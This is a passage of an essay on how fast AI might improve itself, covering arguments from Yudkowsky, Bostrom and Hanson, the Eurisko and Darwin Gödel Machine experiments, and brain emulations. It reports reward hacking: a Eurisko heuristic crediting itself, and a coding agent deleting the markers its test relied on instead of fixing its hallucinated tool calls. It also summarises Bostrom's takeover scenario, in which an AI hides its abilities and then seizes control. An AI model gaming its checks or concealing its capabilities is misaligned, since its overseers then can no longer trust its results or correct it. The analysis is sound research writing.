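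The report describes three possible outcomes for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes several times as much work as the last, so an AI that tries to improve itself soon gains almost nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", which Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI improves its software or acquires much more hardware, and uses the gains to make further gains "on short timescales", without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. The third scenario assumes these short timescales. High returns would not guarantee them if the best available investment were a factory that took three years to build.

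Yudkowsky then collected historical evidence about returns, which was mixed. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in playing strength, which suggests diminishing returns. But better software let Deep Rybka 3 reach a rating about 500 points above that of Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, with roughly a fifth of the computing power. Human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become drastically harder to improve. On the other hand, the number of scientific papers had grown exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

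He concluded that no single growth law covers all these cases and that choosing one would settle nothing. He proposed that researchers instead model the causes of growth precisely enough that historical evidence could prove some of the models wrong. This improved on his 2008 post, which had treated any law that led to a gentle takeoff as a fairy tale, but he acknowledged that it left the main question open.

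The report's most direct argument about speed concerns Moore's law. Yudkowsky recalled asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed computing power growing at the same rate even after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. If researchers ran on computers, better computers would make them think faster. If the first doubling of computing speed took 18 months, the next would take only 9, then 4.5, and so on. The total approaches 36 months, at which point the speed would be infinite.

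This is the r = 2 case again, with human engineers setting the initial pace. A thousandfold gain takes almost the full three years, although the tenth doubling takes only about a day. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast, but he thought the general lesson held even if the numbers did not. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if it still needed 18 months to design its next computer. He acknowledged that faster thinking would not speed up the manufacturing equipment to the same extent. The argument requires only researchers that run on computers, and they could speed up in this way without reading or changing their own code.

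### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) devoted a chapter to speed. He measured a takeoff from the point where a machine matches an ordinary adult to the point where it vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. He defined three kinds of takeoff by how long they last, without reference to how the machine works. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. His fast takeoffs are therefore hard takeoffs, while some of his moderate ones count as soft.

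He then proposed an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort, from any source, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a laboratory doubles its effective research effort while the problems become twice as hard, progress continues at the same rate. Bostrom noted that the equation stays qualitative until someone finds a way to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance.

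It refers to no particular design, so he could apply it to anything that thinks. Better nutrition has high recalcitrance in rich countries, where most people already eat enough. Genetic selection might produce much cleverer people, but each generation has to grow up, so he all but ruled out a fast takeoff by that route. Organisations made up of people are limited by how fast people work.

For AI, Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around human level, and several of his reasons don't involve self-rewriting. Programmers might find the one key insight they were missing, as in Yudkowsky's example of the last component. The project might buy more hardware. If the first human-level AI ran on a single personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power. Bostrom also imagined a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of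 a computer. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress, and it then knows more than any person and thinks faster. He called the result at least weakly superintelligent. That is short of the end point of his takeoff, but the main step takes only weeks and doesn't change the AI's algorithms.

Optimization power would rise too, at first because people would put more money and effort into a project that had reached human level. Later the AI might pass what Bostrom called the crossover, beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. He wrote that the AI could improve itself or design a successor, which for his purposes "comes to the same thing".

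Bostrom worked through one example. Before the crossover, people put in constant effort, and the AI doubles in ability every 18 months because it becomes easier to improve as it gets better. At the crossover, the AI's effort equals that of the people. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months. Without the AI's contribution, the same gain, about ten doublings, would have taken 15 years, so the feedback makes the process about ten times as fast. Even so, 18 months is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's own scale. The last part of the gain, from a hundred times the starting level to a thousand times, takes about a week, so whether the takeoff counts as fast again depends on the level from which one measures it.

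Bostrom offered the example only as an illustration. He drew from it the weaker of the causal claims that might connect design to speed, that feedback of this kind tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. He also wrote that an AI's ability might double in "mere seconds" if the growth came from better algorithms, or from stored knowledge and hardware that it had not yet used. But that short interval comes from assuming that the work goes on at electronic speed, and the equation works equally well with an interval of seconds or years.

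### The seed AI returns

Two chapters later, Bostrom described how an AI might take over the world in four phases. In the first, researchers build a seed AI and do most of the work of improving it. In the second, it becomes better at AI design than they are, and a rapid series of self-improvements produces an intelligence explosion. Bostrom didn't say how long this phase would last. In the third, the AI makes plans in secret and hides its abilities from its programmers. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy and carries out its plans openly, perhaps starting by killing everyone.

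A reader who knew only this scenario would conclude that a hard takeoff starts with a seed AI. Grace's *Superintelligence 8*, her summary of the chapter for the same reading group, describes the second phase as the one in which the seed AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and so causes the explosion. The abstract of *Superintelligence* also links the two, in a sentence about whether people could build a seed AI so as to survive an intelligence explosion.

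Bostrom connected the two claims more firmly in his description of a seed AI. He wrote that its most essential features are that it is easy to improve and good at improving intelligence. In his equation's terms, it has low recalcitrance and supplies a lot of optimization power, so by definition it will improve quickly once its skills have developed. Yudkowsky's 1999 definition did not require a seed AI to be easy to improve. The remaining improvements to a seed AI in his sense might all be small or take years to test, and it would then lack the first of Bostrom's two features.

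The scenario does not need the stronger definition, because Bostrom allowed other routes in the same chapter. For instance, an AI whose main talent was strategy might arrange for human programmers to concentrate their efforts on its code rather than rewrite it itself.

### Grace's criticism

Grace broke Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate takeoff into ten steps, adding the assumptions it seemed to need, but did not think it held. The first step is the equation, which she marked as true by definition, so any prediction has to come from the other steps. The fifth, which she considered the most controversial, is that rapid progress before the crossover will either become explosive by itself or bring the AI close to the crossover.

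To show how far away the crossover might be, Grace used Google as an example. Its employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, or 0.5% of their working time. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, they would save 0.05% of their working time, and the company would make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. If Google also cooked its employees' meals, drove their cars and organised their thoughts, and improved all of these by 10%, the gain might approach 10%. Grace found it fairly hard to imagine any project that supplied so many of its own needs. An AI that can rewrite its source code supplies one of them, but it may still depend on other people for chips, electricity, data and experimental results.

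She also looked for evidence that interest and money speed up a technology, as Bostrom expected them to do for AI. Government funding for renewable energy had risen steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress she found showed surprisingly little response, and some were almost straight lines. This was only one example, and she had not studied it closely. A reader replied that he thought extra funding had quickly brought down the cost of sequencing human genomes. The disagreement suggests that the effect varies a great deal between technologies, and Bostrom's argument gives no way to tell how large it would be for AI.

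An unsigned comment under the post calls the case for a faster takeoff "weak". The commenter had expected some measure of how much the effort would grow and how far off the crossover was. Another comment addresses Bostrom's three arguments that algorithms might be easy to improve. It points out that two of them explain only why observers might miss steady progress, and give no reason to expect rapid progress.

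Readers also questioned the AI that masters a library in a few weeks. One wondered why a machine that reads so quickly would not already have read most of the internet while it was still below human level, since reading would help it reach that level. Likewise, if more computers help and are cheap, the project has probably bought them already. Another reader suggested that an AI might be unable to use text until its programmers found the right algorithm, so the library would still be unread when they did. But he conceded that someone would then have to explain why the ability to read had appeared so suddenly, and that the unread library could not explain it.

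## Programs that did rewrite themselves: EURISKO, the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom argued about a program nobody had built, but there were programs that rewrote parts of themselves. One of them, Eurisko, was older than the argument. If a self-rewriting design brings speed, these programs might show some sign of it, with each change making the next one come sooner or bring a larger improvement.

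### Eurisko: rules that changed rules

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976, after his earlier program, AM, had mostly stopped producing useful results. AM invented mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. For example, replacing one word in a test for a set whose members are all sets could produce a test for a list whose members are all lists. Many of the results made sense, because Lisp can express simple mathematics in a few lines. But as the definitions of AM's new concepts grew to half a page, the same small changes rarely produced anything useful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed this decline to AM's failure to find new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the subjects its concepts had introduced.

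Eurisko was supposed to find its own heuristics. Lenat stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so that one heuristic could work on another. *EURISKO* (1983) gives an example in which one heuristic recommended generalizing anything that had worked many times. Eurisko applied it to another heuristic with a record of success, making a copy in which "and" became "or" in a condition. The copy came up for consideration much more often than the original but was useful no more often. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one that became permanent, against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

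In the early years, such changes almost always made heuristics worse. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, which could run to more than a page of code, and a small change to that much code usually breaks it. Lenat gradually divided these parts into dozens of labelled slots, one for each type of condition or action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the same kinds of change began to produce good heuristics. Because each slot had a known purpose, the program could usually change its contents sensibly. This supports Yudkowsky's later view that a program can redesign itself only if it has a record of what its parts are for.

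Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under rules that fill more than a hundred pages. The program simulated battles, compared the winning fleets with the losing ones, and turned the differences into new design rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships to the 1981 US national tournament. Eurisko won with 96, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. It had kept a general rule from the first year, to choose values near an extreme but not quite at it, which quickly led to one of the key ships in the second fleet.

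By then the program had spent about 1,300 hours of computing on the game. Lenat let it run overnight, and each morning he read through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the victory 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. The program's share of the work grew over time. Each concept had a record of its creator, and the journalist George Johnson reported that these records at first all named Lenat but increasingly named heuristics. Still, Lenat was correcting the program every day, so its pace cannot show how fast a program would improve by itself.

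Eurisko did much less well when it worked on its own underlying code. Lenat had given it access to the code that controlled what it did next, hoping it would improve it. Every attempt introduced bugs, and Lenat thought this was partly because the program had not mastered programming. It also tried replacing a slow Lisp function with a similar but faster one throughout its code. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements were errors.

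The gains ran out for several reasons. In the war game, the program exhausted its list of things to try. In elementary mathematics, about 500 hours of computing produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that people had already explored these subjects too thoroughly. In chip design, which was newer, Eurisko found useful devices, but only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took ten times as much computing as the war game. New subjects also required new kinds of slot, roughly one for every seven heuristics.

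Most of what Eurisko learned was therefore about fleets, numbers and circuits. Little of it made the program better at programming or at finding heuristics in the next subject, so its gains did not build on each other for long.

### The Gödel machine: no change without a proof

Eurisko tried changes and kept the ones that seemed to work. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) instead proposed a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is useful.

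The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part deals with the outside world, perhaps badly, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the computer's hardware, the entire starting program, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the quantity that the machine should maximize. Schmidhuber's usual choice for this quantity is the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

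u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here t is the present step, T is the last step of the machine's life, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value.

The proof searcher then looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's code, together with a proof that running it now gives a higher u than leaving the code as it is. The code stays the same until the searcher finds such a pair. As soon as it does, the machine runs the program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

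If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but the machine can expect 120 if it waits for a better one. The required theorem is then false, so the machine waits. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its definition of reward, so it does not get stuck after a series of small improvements that lead nowhere.

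The Gödel machine is close to a pure form of the seed AI design, because it has a complete description of its own code, reasons about it and can replace all of it. But the definition doesn't specify how long a proof takes to find. Schmidhuber based the initial searcher on universal search, a method that runs all possible proof-writing programs side by side and gives more time to the shorter ones. In the simplest version, an n-bit program gets about 1/2ⁿ of the total time. Suppose the shortest program that can prove a useful rewrite is 60 bits long and would need one second if it ran alone. The search would then take about 2⁶⁰ seconds, or over 36 billion years, to produce the proof.

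Schmidhuber showed that his searcher has an optimal order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors, even one as large as 2⁶⁰. He acknowledged that the measure could hide large slowdowns. The machine could remove them by rewriting its searcher, but the slow searcher would first have to prove that the rewrite was useful.

A machine satisfies the definition whether it finds its first proof in a second, needs 36 billion years to find it, or never changes at all. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber's machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves a related limit, that no general procedure can decide for every possible change whether it is an improvement.

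The Gödel machine is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a program that rewrites itself must, by definition, improve quickly. It is weaker evidence about what such programs would do in practice, because an engineer who wanted fast progress would not require a proof before each rewrite.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement of proof because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. Even a change as apparently useful as an extra tool for running tests may confuse an AI that writes code, depending on how its developers trained it. The new system instead makes a change and then measures the result.

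The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a scaffold around a language model (a neural network trained on text). The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the scaffold gave it one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants. It uses records of that agent's failures to propose one improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer, and the agent makes the change to its own code. The system tests the new version on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. Every version that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores poorly, because a later version might build on it.

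The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects written in Python. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a similar run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It produced a new agent roughly every four hours, which was possible because nobody had to retrain the model.

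The edits were ordinary software engineering. One let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of having to overwrite the whole file. Another made it try again if it had changed only the tests. Later versions made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. The final agent did about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked, which solved 51.0% of the same tasks, but it did not match the best commercial systems.

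Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one component missing or changed. The Polyglot figures here come from a smaller set of tasks than the ones above.

| Run | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
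| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The run in which the starting agent makes all the edits is the most useful here because it removes self-editing and keeps nearly everything else. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, while the full system gained 30 in the same number of rounds. Self-editing therefore helped, which supports the weaker causal claim that self-rewriting speeds up progress. The Polyglot result is fairly stable, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

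But a run with a fixed editor, and so no self-editing, achieved nearly two-thirds of the SWE-bench gain. It cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the self-editing run, but its progress tapered off early and more money might not have taken it much further. The archive made a bigger difference than self-editing. Without it, the system gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. People had written the code that managed the archive and chose agents from it, and the agents could not change that code.

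### Successors that can edit more

Several later systems changed how the search chooses agents or how much of the program an agent can edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from late 2025, rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, since a mediocre agent may have excellent ones. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew each agent's true rating could do everything a Gödel machine does. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate the rating from a limited number of tests. Live-SWE-Agent, also from 2025, improves its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

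*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went furthest towards a program that can rewrite its own method of improvement. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the human-written procedure that turned test records into a proposed change. The design also relied on agents getting better at editing themselves as they got better at their task. This is plausible for coding, but an agent that learns to write better poems does not become a better programmer. A hyperagent is a single program that can edit both the part of itself that does the task and the part that makes the edits.

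The researchers tried hyperagents on coding, reviewing scientific papers, designing rewards for robots, and grading solutions to hard mathematics problems. The hyperagents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of their own performance, which helped them make better edits, even in a subject they had not practised. For example, hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics could produce better agents for grading mathematics, and nearly all of this benefit came from the part that made the edits. This is evidence of recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's strict sense, in which each version becomes better at improving the versions after it.

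The hyperagents' results are not evidence that self-improvement speeds up. On Polyglot, their gains were comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, although they could rewrite more of themselves. The comparison is slightly unfair to the hyperagents, because people had designed the older system's fixed procedure specifically for coding. But Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Their experiments used fixed models and sets of tasks, and the main experiments also used a fixed rule for choosing which agent to edit next.

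### The model inside and the test outside

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can change how it uses its language model, but not the weights that hold the model's knowledge and reasoning ability, which stayed the same through all 80 rounds. When the researchers put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the finished scaffold, the SWE-bench score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% without any further edits. The scaffold still mattered a great deal, because the newer model scored only 19.0% in the original one.

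A scaffold can also suit one model much better than another. The Polyglot run tested its agents with OpenAI's o3-mini, and the resulting scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of the original gain may have come from working around o3-mini's weaknesses, and a model has a limited number of those. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a future version could rewrite its own training code and produce a new model, but left this out because of the computation and complexity. Other researchers have built models that change their own weights.

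The other limit is that people supplied the measure of success. Even a Gödel machine needs people to define its reward before it can prove that any change is an improvement. Eurisko showed how easily a program can satisfy such a measure without getting better. One of its first new heuristics soon had nearly the highest possible score. Lenat could not see why until he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. He eventually had to put a small part of the code where the heuristics could not modify it.

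Something very similar happened four decades later, when Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to see if it could fix a fault in agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote out an invented command and result when it should have used a real tool. The test looked for markers that the scaffold added to the record of real tool use. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was making up a result. One agent got a perfect score after two edits by removing the markers, which its instructions told it not to change, without fixing the problem. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents because this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see that code.

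Both cases suggest that a program that could rewrite everything, including its own test, might quickly reach a perfect score and stop improving. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain that if the same model proposes a change, sets the target and judges the result, a higher score may show only that the model has become more self-consistent. They add that an independent check doesn't have to come from a person, and could instead be a proof checker, a measurement or an experiment. Some newer systems also let the test change. Zhang and colleagues' paper on introspection describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its evaluators along with its agents, but in separate periods to keep the standard from shifting too quickly.

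An independent check takes time and money. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so they went through all 60 tasks. Those tests cost over $14,000, most of the price of the run. Programming is one of the easier subjects to test. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, an earlier paper on the ideas behind Eurisko, Lenat noted that very few fields let a program collect its own data. The easiest were mathematics, programming and games, which a computer can represent completely. In molecular biology, a program could propose experiments, but at the time no machine could carry them out.

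### Whether these programs were too weak to count

Someone who expects a seed AI to improve very quickly can fairly object that none of this tested the idea. Eurisko could not program well enough to edit its own control code. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a 2024 model that could become smarter only if people retrained it. Neither came close to the general ability of the AI researchers whose work a seed AI is supposed to take over.

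Zhang and colleagues' introspection paper offers a theory that would support this objection. It draws on the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build ones at least as complex. The paper suggests that a system crosses a similar threshold for self-improvement when it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of its own workings. It argues that current language models can do this only partially. If there is such a threshold, a long record of programs that stalled below it would tell us little about the first program above it. But the paper presents the threshold as a hypothesis by analogy, and it does not measure how close any system is or say how quickly a system would improve after crossing it.

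Eurisko's failure is even less informative given Yudkowsky's argument. He expected self-improving programs either to stop improving or to take off, and Hanson would also have predicted that a weak one would stop, so the failure is little evidence for or against Yudkowsky.

The evidence does bear on the broader claim that being able to rewrite itself is enough to make a program improve rapidly. Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine could both rewrite themselves to some extent, but their results depended heavily on other things, such as Lenat's daily corrections, the archive and the model. The evidence bears much less on whether self-rewriting becomes more valuable as a program becomes more capable. Researchers could test this by repeating the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run with a series of stronger models making the edits and checking whether the 11-point lead over a fixed editor grows.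 In the 2025 experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits, and the researchers used the newer model only to solve test tasks.

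## Brain emulations: fast change without a program that understands itself

Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote parts of themselves without coming near a takeoff. The only example so far of a hard takeoff with no self-rewriting program has been Greg Bear's story. Brain emulation is a better example, because writers have described a mechanism for it and argued in detail about how fast it would work.

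### Copying a mind without understanding it

To make an emulation, technicians would scan a preserved brain finely enough to record its neurons and their connections, add rules for how each part responds to its inputs, and run the result on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom say in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that the technicians would need to know what each small part does from moment to moment, but very little about why the whole produces intelligence. The technicians would still need some broader understanding to decide which details to record and how to test the copy.

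In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared emulating a brain to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can translate it line by line without knowing how the whole program works.

The person who was copied would understand how the emulation works no better than the technicians. An emulated contract lawyer would remember contract law but could not read her own synapses. The code that applies the rules for neurons might be short and clear, but her skills would lie in the scanned data, which nobody could interpret. An emulation therefore lacks the self-understanding that defines a seed AI.

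### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson's June 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, forecast the economic effects of emulations. By his figures, the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15. The last two transitions between eras each made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. After another such transition, he wrote, the economy would double every week to month, though dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

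He thought that machines able to do most human mental work could cause this even if they never became smarter than people. Factories could produce workers as needed, without the years of raising and educating a child, and he estimated that this alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would also start to fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a bigger computer industry would make computing improve even faster. Employers could train a few candidates intensively and copy only the best. In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a firm copying one trained emulation a million times.

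"Emulations Go Foom", Hanson's post of 22 November 2008, describes how such an economy might begin. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted it, with some of the comments, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In this scenario, dozens of groups try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, and most fail within a decade. When one succeeds, its rivals attract heavy investment, so the leading group is unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. That group first cuts the cost of running its emulation by several orders of magnitude, after which further cuts get harder. It starts selling emulated workers when they cost much less than human ones, but regulators and customers may take months or years to accept them. Fast emulations then work on priorities such as better chips, and the whole economy speeds up.

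Hanson estimated in the June article that if this transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would start doubling every year within three years of a noticeable break from the trend. It might then grow a millionfold in the next two years. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) reports his forecast that the transition would take less than a decade. In either case the change would take years, which is too slow for a hard takeoff.

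### Shulman's emulated engineers

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied the same day with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008). He focused on the point when running an emulated engineer costs less than a human engineer's salary. The project can then copy its best engineers and have them improve the emulation software. Each efficiency gain lets the same computers run more emulated engineers, who look for further gains.

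Shulman described this process in words that amount to a short equation:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Here s is the research done so far on emulation design, in researcher-years, and t is time. h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As s grows, the software becomes more efficient, so e rises.

In Shulman's equation, h multiplies everything on the right-hand side, so ten times more hardware makes the same series of improvements happen ten times as fast. h has the same role as k in the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, and does not affect whether returns diminish. Shulman, however, expected ten times more hardware to turn steady growth into "an immediate explosion".

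With a thousand times more hardware, the thousandfold gain that took 87 years at r = 0.5 and k = 0.7 per year would take about 32 days, so a hard takeoff by this route would not need explosive returns.

Shulman thought a government might supply the hardware by giving the project a large share of the country's server farms. A private project might sell music, games and books online without revealing that emulations had made them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

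Hanson objected that Shulman had forgotten opportunity cost. A firm that uses an emulated engineer for its own research gives up the income from renting that engineer out, and anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would get its engineers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. Shulman added that until rivals learned to make cheap emulations, the leader's research money would buy far more than theirs. They were again arguing about whether one project would pull ahead, not about how fast the software would improve.

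They also disagreed about whether copies of one person would cooperate. Hanson doubted that they would, pointing out that twins fight. Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressure would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

### A year of thought in nine hours

An emulation that runs at a thousand times human speed does a year of thinking in 8.8 hours. If an engineer needs a year to learn how the emulation software works, her emulation can start at nine in the morning and finish before six in the evening. The project can then make a thousand copies of the trained emulation, which together do a thousand engineer-years of work by three the next morning.

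The copies and the extra speed both use hardware, so a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed need about a million times as much computing as one emulation at human speed. Copies are enough when people can divide a job into separate parts, but speed matters more when each step depends on the one before. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg judged that 10,000 people researching for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten. The two are equal in Shulman's equation, since both come to 10,000 researcher-years. Faster emulations partly avoid the problem Sandberg described, because each can do its own thinking in sequence.

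Some work still takes as long as before:

| Task | Time on an ordinary clock | Time for an emulation at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A year of study, design or programming | 8.8 hours | 1 year |
| Watching a modified emulation for a month of its life, at the same speed | 44 minutes | 1 month |
| Growing neurons for an experiment | 1 to 3 months | 83 to 250 years |
| Building a chip factory in three years | 3 years | 3,000 years |

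If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would finish it in a year and three days, only about ten times as fast. Hanson noted in 1994 that fast emulations would also find ordinary computers sluggish, and that at first most of their colleagues would be people working at human speed. Paying for very fast emulations might not be worthwhile until many of them worked together.

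This explains much of the difference between the two forecasts. Hanson was describing a whole economy, which has to build factories, move goods and win over customers. Shulman chose one task, improving emulation software, that engineers could do almost entirely on computers. They could test a new version by running it and checking that the emulated person stayed sane, and this test would speed up along with the rest of the work.

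### Which obstacle falls last

Shulman's scenario needs a large amount of computing power as soon as emulation works. Whether that much computing power would be available depends on which technology had been delaying emulation.

Suppose scanning and neuroscience are ready first, and researchers are waiting for better computers. The first emulation will run as soon as the richest project can afford the hardware, which might cost a billion dollars. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, the hardware for an emulation will cost a million dollars about 15 years later. Better software could shorten that time, but the project won't have spare hardware to run large numbers of emulated engineers.

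Now suppose that the computers are ready first and the neuroscience takes another 30 years. By then the price of computing has halved 20 times, so the same billion dollars pays for about a million emulations at human speed, or a thousand at a thousand times human speed. They could all start work almost immediately. This is a hardware overhang, and it could shorten a takeoff from years to weeks even if the emulations and their software were identical.

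Shulman and Sandberg examined the same question for AI in general in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). In his summary of their talk, Sandberg concluded that AI that arrives as soon as the hardware allows should at first improve at roughly the pace of hardware, while AI that arrives late because researchers lacked an insight could improve abruptly. He added that emulations could have the same hardware overhang if neuroscience held them back.

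In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) later simulated 100,000 futures with randomly chosen dates for each technology. Computing power was the last to arrive in 56% of them and neuroscience in 35%. When computing was last, a million dollars initially bought no more than one emulation at human speed. When scanning or neuroscience was last, the same money typically bought fewer than a thousand emulations, but in extreme cases it bought billions. With a different set of historical data on computing costs, neuroscience was last in 51% of the successful futures and computing in 32%. Sandberg warned that the results depended heavily on his own guesses. They are therefore poor evidence about which technology is more likely to arrive last, but they show how much the initial number of emulations could depend on it.

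The order would also affect how much warning people had. If computing were the last obstacle, researchers would emulate smaller animals first, so everyone could see human emulation coming. A final breakthrough in neuroscience might instead come after decades of apparent stagnation.

Emulation is still far off. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, reports that the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The simulated worm can move but cannot learn. The memo roughly estimates that one human emulation would need 20,000 H100-class chips, a type widely used for AI, mainly to hold the data about its synapses. It forecasts 40 million such chips worldwide by the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 emulations. The chips would also have to exchange results at every small step of the simulation, limiting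 each emulation to about five times human speed.

On these figures, there would be no overhang if neuroscientists finished their part tomorrow. A million emulations would need 500 times as many chips as exist, and none would run at close to a thousand times human speed. A much simpler model of the brain might change this. The memo cites an estimate that the brain's cognitive work takes about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed simulation does, but its author could not say how much engineers could simplify an emulation and still preserve the person.

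### Self-improvement without self-understanding

Yudkowsky's first reaction to Hanson's post was that emulations are "nonrecursive", because they are only people in silicon. But he thought that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would need to understand the mind well enough to make it smarter too.

Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom's report likewise expected that early emulations, built before anyone had learned which parts mattered, would need finer detail than later ones. An engineer could leave out one type of molecule, run the emulation and see whether the person still thought normally. This process requires careful testing but no theory of intelligence. It is closest to the lowest of Yudkowsky's four grades of understanding code, at which an AI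 makes a program faster without changing its method. Nobody knows how much detail engineers could remove this way before they needed a deeper understanding.

Until then, Shulman's engineers would be improving the software that runs them without understanding their own minds. This is recursive self-improvement, since each efficiency gain lets more of them run and look for the next one, but it does not involve a seed AI.

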